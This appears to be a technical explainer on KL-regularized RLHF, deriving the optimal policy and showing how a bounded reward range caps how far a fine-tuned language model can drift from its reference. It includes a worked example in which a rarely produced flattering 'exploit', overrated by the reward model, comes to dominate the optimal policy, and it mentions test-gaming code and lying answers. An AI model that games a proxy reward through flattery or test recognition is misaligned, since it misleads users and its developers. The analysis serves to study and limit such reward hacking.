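# How bounded rewards cap policy drift under KL-regularized optimization

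## What does KL-regularized training maximize, and which policy is best under it?

KL-regularized optimization fine-tunes a language model to maximize its average reward minus a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fixed starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use this method in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward represents people's preferences, and in training on problems whose answers a program can check. The best policy, meaning the model that maximizes this objective, has an exact formula. When the reward stays within a fixed range, the best policy can change the probability of any response from its value under the starting model by only a limited factor.

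### Policies, rewards and the penalty

Given a prompt $x$, a language model samples a response $y$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It therefore defines a probability $\pi(y|x)$ for every possible response to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution $\pi$ is called a policy.

The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number assigned to a response. A program can often compute it for code or mathematics, but for qualities like helpfulness or good style it usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses people choose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four continuations of the same text, asked for the best one, and fitted a reward model to the choices. Because the reward model is a proxy for human judgment, it can give a high score to a response that people would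 judge to be poor, and hard optimization tends to produce such responses.

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model from which the penalty counts departures. In the usual RLHF pipeline, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay it out, this is the model after supervised fine-tuning on good examples and before any training on the reward. The KL divergence from it is

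$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

One can estimate the KL divergence by drawing many responses from the trained policy, dividing each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats, and a response that has become about 2.72 times more likely has a log ratio of one nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

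The KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's own responses, so it grows much more when training makes a rare response common than when training removes it. Making a one-in-a-thousand response certain gives a divergence of $\log 1000$, about 6.9 nats, while removing that response and spreading its probability proportionally over the rest gives about 0.001 nats.

For a given prompt, training aims to maximize

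$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over responses drawn from $\pi$, and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, is a positive number that sets the exchange rate between reward and nats. The full objective averages $J$ over prompts. Ziegler and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for one summarization task and 0.03 for another. In some other runs they adjusted $\beta$ during training to steer the divergence toward a target, 10 nats in the case of a task that rewarded cheerful text.

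Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward, since variety alone does not increase average reward. With an imperfect reward, the policy can also collapse onto narrow responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them, as described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty partly to keep the policy where the reward model was accurate, and partly to keep the text coherent and on topic, which their labelers were not asked to judge.

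Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, optimizes this objective, but that some later recipes drop the KL penalty as too conservative for long chains of reasoning. Dropping the penalty sets $\beta = 0$, and the formulas below then do not apply.

### Deriving the best policy

Prompts do not interact if the policy is free to be any distribution at all, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt. The trick is to write down the answer first and then rewrite the objective in terms of it. Let

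$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\bigr].$$

Now put this expression in place of $r$ in the objective. The two terms in $\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

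$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)} = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero at $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for every other policy. So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimal policy, and the maximum of the objective is $\beta\log Z(x)$. Every other policy falls short of this maximum by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$, so maximizing penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing this divergence.

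$Z(x)$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over responses drawn from the reference policy. Dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one, but it is hard to compute because the average covers every text the model could produce. In a controlled test, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting each by $\exp(r/\beta)$. They then compared trained policies with this estimate. At larger divergences, the method required too many samples to be practical.

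The same formula also follows from calculus. *Learning When to Think* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images and text, sets the derivative of the objective to zero, with a multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log of the likelihood ratio, $\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, must be the same for every response. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from a response where this difference is lower to one where it is higher would raise the objective.

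This result requires $Z(x)$ to be finite, which holds whenever the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. A response with zero probability under the reference also has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its reward. Language models normally give every token some probability, so this seldom rules out a response entirely, though the probability of a whole response can be extremely small. The optimal policy is the best of all distributions, and a real network may not reach it after a finite number of gradient steps.

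The formula is much older than language models. In physics it is the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, with $\beta$ as the temperature. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, writes that Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007 reached it independently in control theory, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control, the control theorists' method, to networks that generate sequences, specifically melodies and molecules. They divided the reward by a constant $c$ and left the divergence unweighted; multiplying by $c$ turns their objective into the one above, with $c$ as $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues then used the penalty on GPT-2 and stated the optimal policy without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) later gave a short proof for language models in *On Reinforcement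 Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, and stressed that the penalty turns reward maximization into matching a target distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley read the same formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence.

### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses. A is the ordinary answer, which the reference policy gives 90% of the time. B is a little better, C is better still, and both are rarer than A. D is an exploit, such as a run of empty flattery, that the reference policy produces one time in a thousand and the reward model mistakenly scores highest. With $\beta = 1$, the calculation goes as follows.

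| Response | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Product with reference probability | Optimal probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.209 | 0.23 |
| B | 0.090 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 0.057 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.009 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.181 | 0.042 | 4.66 |
| D (exploit) | 0.001 | 8 | 2,980.96 | 2.981 | 0.692 | 692 |

The products add up to $Z = 4.306$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the optimal probabilities. The exploit goes from 0.1% of responses to 69%. Average reward rises from 0.125 to 5.72, and subtracting the KL penalty of 4.26 nats leaves a penalized score of 1.46, which equals $\log Z$, as expected.

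A policy dominated by the exploit is optimal under this reward and this $\beta$, so a more thorough optimizer would only get closer to it. The reference policy scores 0.125 on the objective, and the best policy that never gives D scores 0.28. A policy that always gives D has a reward of 8 and a penalty of 6.91, for a score of 1.09. The penalty still applies to the optimal policy, which incurs $\log 692$, or 6.54, each time it gives D, but the reward of 8 is larger.

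Response B loses probability even though its reward of 1 is well above the reference policy's average of 0.125. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, and the exploit raises that threshold to 1.46. One badly overrated response, even a very rare one, therefore takes probability from decent responses as well as mediocre ones.

Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.5 raises the exploit's share of the optimal policy from 4.8% to 99.9%.

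### What happens to the odds

$Z(x)$ is the awkward part of the formula, and it disappears as soon as one compares two responses to the same prompt. Dividing $\pi^*(y|x)$ by $\pi^*(y'|x)$ gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y'|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The optimal odds are the reference odds times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and $\beta$. In the example, we can therefore compute the odds of D against A without knowing anything about B or C. The reference odds are 1 to 900. The reward difference is 8, so the factor is $e^8$, about 2,981, and the odds become 3.3 to 1 in favor of D, the exploit.

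Differences in reward are exponentiated, so even a modest gap can have a drastic effect. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to argue that the loss of variety often seen after such training results from the objective itself and would appear under any algorithm that optimized it correctly.

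The odds formula also shows how a faulty reward does harm. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a paper on image generators, considers two samples that the reference makes equally likely. If the proxy reward ranks the worse one higher, the optimal policy will produce it more often, because the formula does not include true quality.

When two responses have equal reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as under the reference policy. This matters most for rewards that are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman's paper on binary rewards gives an example with five possible outputs. Three are correct, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the two wrong ones have 0.25 each. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimal policy approaches 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 on the correct outputs, so all the probability moves to them in the original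 proportions. Any other split among the three would earn the same average reward. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize the drawback that lowering $\beta$ does not help a rare correct solution catch up with a common one.

Because only differences between rewards matter, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy. The constant multiplies every $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. In the example, rewards of 100, 101, 103 and 108 would produce the same four optimal probabilities as 0, 1, 3 and 8. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, as Rafailov and colleagues prove.

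Adding the same constant to every response's reward for a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This is convenient because a reward model fitted to people's choices between responses to the same prompt has no definite zero. Under the usual models of choice, adding any constant to all of a prompt's scores fits the data equally well. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference. Only the scaling changes the optimal policy. The limit on how far the odds can move depends on the distance between the lowest and highest scores, so it is the same whether a prompt's scores run from 0 to 8 or from −4 to 4.

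## How far can a bounded reward move the optimal policy?

For a given prompt, let $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ be the lowest and highest rewards that any response can get. The reward range is $R = r_{\max} - r_{\min}$, and dividing it by the KL coefficient $\beta$ gives the range-to-penalty ratio, $L = R/\beta$. The objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for each nat of KL divergence, so $L$ is the number of nats at which the penalty equals the whole reward range. In the four-response example, the rewards run from 0 to 8 and $\beta$ is 1, so $L = 8$.

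### The cap on a single response

Under the optimal policy, the likelihood ratio of a response is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}.$$

The numerator lies between $\exp(r_{\min}/\beta)$ and $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$. So does $Z(x)$, because it is an average of such terms over the reference policy's responses. The ratio is largest when the numerator is as big as possible and $Z(x)$ as small as possible, and it is smallest in the opposite case. Therefore

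$$e^{-L} \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{L}.$$

The cap holds for any reference policy, any response length and any way the reward ranks the responses. In the example, the cap is $e^8$, or about 2,981, and the exploit becomes 692 times more likely.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) state this cap as a lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* for rewards between 0 and 1, where $L$ is $1/\beta$. They remark that earlier studies had largely overlooked it. They also note that the ratio between two candidate policies can be infinite without the KL penalty. The penalty ensures that the optimal policy can still produce every response the reference policy can.

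Their lemma also covers a kind of training that has no reward function. Some methods use only a model of how often people prefer one response to another, and train two policies against each other, each maximizing its chance of being preferred minus a KL penalty. At equilibrium, the two policies are identical and have the same exponential form as before. A response's chance of being preferred to one from the equilibrium policy takes the place of its reward. This chance lies between 0 and 1, so the cap $e^{1/\beta}$ holds automatically.

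The log of the likelihood ratio is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, the log ratios are the rewards divided by $\beta$ and shifted by a constant, so the highest and lowest differ by exactly $L$. The two-sided cap alone would allow a difference of $2L$, from $-L$ to $L$. In the example, the log ratio is 6.54 for the exploit and −1.46 for the ordinary answer, a difference of 8.

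The probabilities under each policy sum to one, so the responses cannot all become more likely or all become less likely, and the interval of log ratios must contain zero. The optimal policy therefore can't multiply one response's probability by nearly $e^L$ and another's by nearly $e^{-L}$. If a rare response becomes almost $e^L$ times more likely, even the lowest-reward response keeps almost all of its probability.

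$R$ is the range for one prompt, which may be much smaller than the range of the reward model as a whole. Suppose a reward model gives scores from 0 to 1, but every response to some easy prompt scores between 0.80 and 0.85. For that prompt $R$ is 0.05, and at $\beta = 0.1$ no response can become more than 1.65 times as likely. $R$ can also be larger than the range among responses that appear in practice. It covers every response the reference policy could produce, so one absurd string with a terrible score widens it even if that string is too unlikely to ever be sampled.

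### Tighter caps from knowing the reference policy

The ratio could equal $e^L$ only if $Z(x)$ took its minimum value, which would require the reference policy to earn the lowest reward every time and so never give the top response. The ratio therefore stays below $e^L$ but approaches it as the top response gets rarer. Some knowledge of the reference policy gives a lower cap.

One useful quantity is the reference policy's average reward. The exponential function is convex, so the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ is at least the exponential of the average of $r/\beta$ (this is Jensen's inequality). Putting that in place of $Z(x)$ gives

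$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

This version of the cap depends on the distance from the reference policy's average reward to the maximum reward. If the average is halfway up the range, the cap is $e^{L/2}$, which for $L = 10$ is 148 instead of 22,026. The formula doesn't use the lowest reward, so it also works when rewards have an upper bound but no lower bound. In the example, the average reward is 0.125, close to the bottom of the range, so the cap only falls from 2,981 to 2,631.

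The other useful quantity is $p$, the reference policy's total probability of giving a response with the highest reward. These responses alone contribute $p\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$ to $Z(x)$, so no likelihood ratio can exceed $1/p$. This bound is trivial if only one response has the top score, since its probability can't exceed one anyway, but it is more informative when several responses tie. Suppose a thousand different correct proofs share 10% of the reference policy's probability, about 0.01% each. The optimal policy can't make any of them more than ten times as likely, however small $\beta$ becomes.

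Counting the top responses at $r_{\max}$ and everything else at $r_{\min}$ combines $L$ and $p$ in a single cap:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p+(1-p)\,e^{-L}}.$$

This combined cap is always below both $1/p$ and $e^L$. In the example, $p$ is 0.001, so $1/p$ is 1,000 and the combined cap is 749. The true figure is lower, at 692, because responses B and C score above the minimum, which makes $Z(x)$ a bit larger than the value used in the formula.

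### Sets of responses

The probability of any one long text is minute, and people seldom care about an exact string. They care about kinds of response, such as answers that flatter the user or code that passes the tests by recognizing them. Let $E$ be any set of responses and let $q$ be its probability under the reference policy. Each response in $E$ contributes at most $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$ times its reference probability to $Z(x)$, and each response outside $E$ contributes at least $\exp(r_{\min}/\beta)$ times its own. Dividing the two totals gives

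$$\frac{\pi^*(E)}{1-\pi^*(E)} \;\le\; e^{L}\,\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi^*(E)\;\le\;\frac{q\,e^{L}}{1-q+q\,e^{L}}.$$

The odds of any event can grow or shrink by at most a factor of $e^L$, no matter how many responses the event includes. This cap holds even if the reward model can't detect the event, so it applies equally to "the answer is in French" and "the answer contains a lie".

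With $L = 5$ the factor is 148. A behavior that the reference policy shows once in a million responses can reach at most 0.015%, while one that starts at 1% can reach 60%. An event with a starting probability of $1/(1+e^{L/2})$ can rise the most in percentage points, ending at one minus that probability. This is a rise from 38% to 62% for $L = 1$, from 7.6% to 92.4% for $L = 5$, and from 0.7% to 99.3% for $L = 10$. At $L = 10$, the cap therefore meaningfully restricts only behavior that the reference policy shows much less often than once in 150 responses.

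Developers usually measure how often a behavior occurs across many prompts, and the cap also applies to that overall rate. The limit on $\pi^*(E)$ is concave in $q$, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so the average of the limits over many prompts is no higher than the limit at the average $q$. If $L$ is at most 5 on every prompt, the odds of the behavior across the whole set therefore also grow by a factor of at most $e^5$.

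### Pass-or-fail rewards

The odds cap becomes an equality when every response in $E$ has the highest reward and every response outside it has the lowest. That is exactly the situation when a program checks an answer and gives 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, with $E$ the set of correct answers. Here $R = 1$ and $L = 1/\beta$. If $p$ is the reference policy's success rate on the prompt, the optimal policy's success rate is

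$$\mu = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

so the odds of success grow by exactly $e^{1/\beta}$.

When $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's odds of success are 22,026 times the reference policy's. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 99.6% of the time. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, the success rate rises to only 2.2%. Each correct answer to the easier problem becomes 99.6 times as likely, close to the $1/p$ limit of 100, while each correct answer to the harder one becomes about 21,550 times as likely, close to the $e^L$ limit. The two limits are equal when $p = e^{-L}$, here about one in 22,000, and the success rate on a problem of that difficulty rises to about 50%.

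One can also run the calculation backwards. Dymetman, in the paper on binary rewards, solves for the KL coefficient that produces a chosen success rate:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}+\log\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

A model that starts at 10% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 50% needs 0.45. A model already at 90% needs an infinite $\beta$, which means no change. The formula gives about 0.062 for the one-in-a-million problem. Dymetman argues from these figures that $\beta$ is hard to interpret on its own, and that developers should instead choose a target success rate, estimate $p$ by running the checker on a batch of the base model's answers, and compute $\beta$ from the two. The advice is harder to apply when a training set mixes easy and hard problems, because the same $\beta$ gives a different success rate for each problem.

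### The cap on total drift

The caps so far limit how much the probability of a response or a behavior can change. The objective also gives a rough limit on the KL divergence, which measures the drift of the whole distribution. The reference policy has zero penalty, and the optimal policy's penalized reward is at least as high. The optimal policy's penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence, therefore can't exceed its gain in expected reward over the reference policy, which is at most $R$. Dividing by $\beta$ gives a divergence of at most $L$ nats.

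Data privacy researchers worked out the exact limit while studying the same formula for another purpose. Differential privacy requires the output of a computation to have almost the same distribution whether or not any one person's data is included. When the output is a choice from a list, a common way to meet this standard is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007. It picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of a quality score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, point out that the KL-regularized optimum generalizes this mechanism by adding only a factor of the reference probability.

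In *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, Durfee and Rogers (2019) studied private ways to publish lists such as the most-read articles, and introduced a condition on private algorithms that later work calls "bounded range". Dong, Durfee and Rogers (2020), in *Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity*, define it by comparing an algorithm's output distributions with and without one person's data. The algorithm has bounded range $\varepsilon$ if the ratio of the two probabilities for any output is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the ratio for any other output. Equivalently, all the log ratios fit in some interval of length $\varepsilon$ that contains zero. The property derived above is this condition with the optimal and reference policies as the two distributions and $\varepsilon = L$.

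Rogers and Steinke (2021), in *A Better Privacy Analysis of the Exponential Mechanism*, give a short proof of a simple limit on the divergence. Draw a response from the optimal policy and let $X$ be its log likelihood ratio. The average of $X$ is the KL divergence, by definition. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about random quantities confined to an interval, implies for an interval of length $L$ that

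$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-X}] \le \exp\!\left(-\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{L^2}{8}\right).$$

The left side is the average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi^*$ over responses drawn from $\pi^*$. The $\pi^*$ cancels, leaving the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1. So $-\mathbb{E}[X] + L^2/8$ can't be negative, and the divergence is at most $L^2/8$.

This is accurate for small $L$ and wasteful for large $L$, where the rough limit of $L$ nats is already better. The exact maximum, which Dong and colleagues derived, is

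$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; w - 1 - \ln w, \qquad w = \frac{L}{e^{L}-1}.$$

Cesar and Rogers (2020) note in *Bounding, Concentrating, and Truncating* that the maximum never exceeds $L^2/8$. For large $L$, $w$ is nearly zero and the maximum is close to $L - 1 - \ln L$.

| $L$ | Cap on a likelihood ratio, $e^L$ | $L^2/8$ (nats) | Exact maximum of the KL divergence (nats) | Worst case: probability of the top reward, before and after |
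|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 34% → 58% |
| 5 | 148 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.7% → 81% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 0.041% → 90% |
| 20 | 485 million | 50 | 16.0 | 1 in 26 million → 95% |

In the four-response example, where $L$ is 8, the maximum is 4.92 nats and the actual divergence is 4.26.

The worst case in every row is a reward with only two values. If $\rho$ is the likelihood ratio of a response, the KL divergence is the average of $\rho\ln\rho$ over the reference policy's responses, and the average of $\rho$ must be 1. When a response's $\rho$ lies inside the allowed interval, we can split its reference probability between the interval's two ends while keeping the average of $\rho$ fixed. This increases the divergence because $\rho\ln\rho$ is convex. Repeating the split for every such response leaves only the two ends, and therefore only two reward values.

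The remaining problem has one variable, the log ratio $a$ of the top-scoring responses. The other responses have log ratio $a - L$. The probabilities under each policy must sum to one, so the optimal policy gives a low-scoring response with probability $(e^a-1)/(e^L-1)$. The divergence is $a$ minus $L$ times this probability, or $a - w(e^a - 1)$. It is largest when $e^a = 1/w$, where it equals $w - 1 - \ln w$.

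A pass/fail checker is therefore the kind of reward that can move a policy furthest for a given $L$, but only on problems of a particular difficulty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence reaches its maximum of 6.7 nats on a problem that the reference policy solves about once in 2,400 attempts. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, the divergence is 4.56 nats. No choice of $\beta$ could raise this above $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, since Dymetman shows that the divergence approaches $-\log p$ as the optimal policy's success rate approaches 100%.

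For the one-in-a-million problem, the KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, even though correct answers become more than 20,000 times more likely. The probability of a rare response can therefore change by a large factor while the divergence stays small, so the odds cap is more useful than the KL divergence to someone worried about a rare behavior.

Knowing that the log ratios fit in an interval of length $L$ gives a much tighter bound on the divergence than knowing only that they lie between $-L$ and $L$. With only the two-sided cap, the divergence could be as high as $L\tanh(L/2)$, a limit that Dong and colleagues quote for general private algorithms. At $L = 1$ that is 0.46 nats, nearly four times the true maximum.

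### The example with its rewards clipped

Clipping a reward means replacing every score above a chosen level with that level. Suppose the developers in the four-response example clip at 3. The exploit D, which scored 8 before clipping, now ties with C, the best honest answer. $L$ falls from 8 to 3, and the cap on the likelihood ratio falls from 2,981 to 20.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimal probability, original reward | Clipped reward | Optimal probability, clipped reward | Likelihood ratio, clipped reward |
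|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.209 | 0 | 0.669 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.057 | 1 | 0.182 | 2.02 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.042 | 3 | 0.134 | 14.9 |
| D (exploit) | 0.001 | 0.692 | 3 | 0.015 | 14.9 |

The exploit ends at 1.5% of responses instead of 69%. The odds cap, calculated from only the exploit's starting probability and $L$, would have guaranteed that this share was at most 2.0%. The KL divergence drops from 4.26 nats to 0.33, and the maximum for this $L$ is 1.01.

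Clipping also raises the probability of the honest answers. It lowers the threshold for gaining probability, $\beta\log Z$, from 1.46 to 0.30, so B ends up at twice its reference probability instead of below it, and C ends up at three times its probability before clipping.

The exploit is still 15 times more likely than under the reference policy. Its reward now equals C's, so their probabilities keep their original ratio of one to nine.

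The result depends heavily on the clip level. If the reward were clipped at 7, one point below the exploit's score, the exploit would make up 45% of responses. If it were clipped at 1, the exploit would stay at 0.2%, but C would reach only 2% because the reward would no longer distinguish C from B. Clipping at 3 works well in this example because 3 happens to be the score of the best honest answer, which a developer would not normally know in advance.

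### The same factor in learning theory

The cap also limits how much an error in the reward can change the optimal policy. If two reward functions differ by at most $\Delta$ on every response, their optimal policies' probabilities for any response differ by at most a factor of $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. This is because the reference probabilities cancel when we divide one policy by the other, so the difference between the rewards replaces the reward in the earlier bound. That difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$, a range of $2\Delta$. Zhang and colleagues use this to get privacy without adding noise. If one person's data can change the estimated reward only slightly, it can change the distribution of the sampled response only slightly too. The same inequality applies to a learned reward and the true one, so an error of up to 0.05 at $\beta = 0.1$ changes no response's optimal probability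 by more than a factor of 2.72.

Theorists who study how fast an algorithm can learn an unknown reward use a cruder version of this bound. If they know only that two rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the difference between the rewards can range from −1 to 1, and the two optimal policies can differ by a factor of up to $e^{2/\beta}$. This factor is large but finite, which makes a very simple learning method work.

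In each round, the method, greedy sampling, estimates the reward from the data so far and samples from the policy that would be optimal if the estimate were right. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner that underrates a good response may stop trying it and never discover the error, so standard methods add a bonus for responses the learner has little data on. Under a KL penalty, the cap ensures that no estimate, however wrong, can make the learner stop trying a response. Its data therefore always covers the responses the true optimal policy would produce, up to the factor above.

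Wu and colleagues studied this method for learning from comparisons between one response drawn from the current policy and one from the reference policy. They proved that regret, the learner's total shortfall from the optimal penalized objective over $T$ rounds, grows only logarithmically with $T$, whereas the best earlier result for general preferences implied growth with $\sqrt{T}$. Their bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is $e^L$ for a reward range of 1.

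In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) removed another term, the eluder dimension, from such guarantees. It measures how hard a class of reward functions is to explore, and it can be very large. When the learner sees scores, their bound for greedy sampling is proportional to $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$. They conclude that greedy sampling has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, and that adding exploration gives a better one as the penalty weakens.

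The exponential factor appears in the known guarantees for greedy sampling, but other methods avoid it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyzes a method with an exploration bonus for the simplest version of the problem, a choice among $K$ options with no prompt. The method's regret is at most proportional to $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$, up to smaller logarithmic terms, and the paper proves that no method can do better than $(K/\beta)\log T$. This bound grows linearly with $1/\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it has a factor of 10 where the exponential factor would be $e^{20}$, about 485 million.

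A learner limited to a fixed dataset can't explore. The difficulty of its task is usually measured by the coverage coefficient, which is how many times more often the target policy gives a response than the data contains it. If the data came from the reference policy, this coefficient is the likelihood ratio, which can't exceed $e^L$. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) constructs difficult cases with coefficients up to $e^{1/(2\beta)}/2$, for rewards with a typical range of about 1. In these cases, the responses that the learner must tell apart appear in the data at a rate inversely proportional to the coefficient. At $\beta = 0.1$ the coefficient can be as high as 74, so these responses may be 74 times scarcer than with perfect coverage.

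Some exponential factors in this literature have a different origin. A bound in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) contains $e^{4R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Factors like this typically come from estimating rewards from people's choices. When one response is far better than another, people nearly always choose it, so it is hard to tell from their choices how large the gap is. The exponent does not contain $\beta$, so weakening the penalty does not change this factor, whereas halving $\beta$ squares $e^L$.

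## What happens when the reward is unbounded, or bounded on one side only?

The cap $e^L$ requires both a highest and a lowest reward, and most reward models guarantee neither. A typical reward model ends in a layer that outputs a single number, with no limit on its size (Mroueh, 2024, *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*). A language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so every prompt has a highest and a lowest reward. But developers don't know these two rewards in advance, and the rewards may be so far apart that $e^L$ is useless. A known bound on one side still helps, though an upper bound helps much more than a lower one.

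### A ceiling without a floor

Suppose rewards can't exceed $r_{\max}$ but can be arbitrarily low. The optimal policy still exists, and $Z(x)$ is at most $\exp(r_{\max}/\beta)$. Combining this with the earlier bound from Jensen's inequality gives

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r]}{\beta}\right).$$

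The lower limit depends on the response's own reward and approaches zero as that reward falls, so a response can lose any fraction of its probability.

A few terrible responses can lower the average enough to make the upper limit far too loose. If 99% of the reference policy's responses score −1, the other 1% score −1,000, and the ceiling is 0, the average is −10.99 and the limit at $\beta = 1$ is about 59,000. The median gives a much tighter limit here. At least half of the responses score the median $m$ or more, so $Z(x)$ is at least half of $\exp(m/\beta)$, and no likelihood ratio can exceed $2\exp((r_{\max}-m)/\beta)$, which is about 5.4 in this example.

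The log-sigmoid transform makes a reward bounded above but not below. The sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns any score $s$ into a number between 0 and 1, so its logarithm is always below 0 but can be arbitrarily negative. With $\log\sigma(s)$ as the reward, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\sigma(s)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, one could sample from this policy by drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping each with probability $\sigma(s)$.

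When the reward is the sigmoid itself, its range is at most 1, so the two-sided cap applies. The table compares the two transforms on the four-response example, where D is the exploit. In the second row, every score is 8 points lower.

| Scores of A, B, C and D | D's share, raw score as reward | D's share, log-sigmoid | D's share, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3, 8 | 69% | 0.19% | 0.16% |
| −8, −7, −5, 0 | 69% | 53% | 0.16% |

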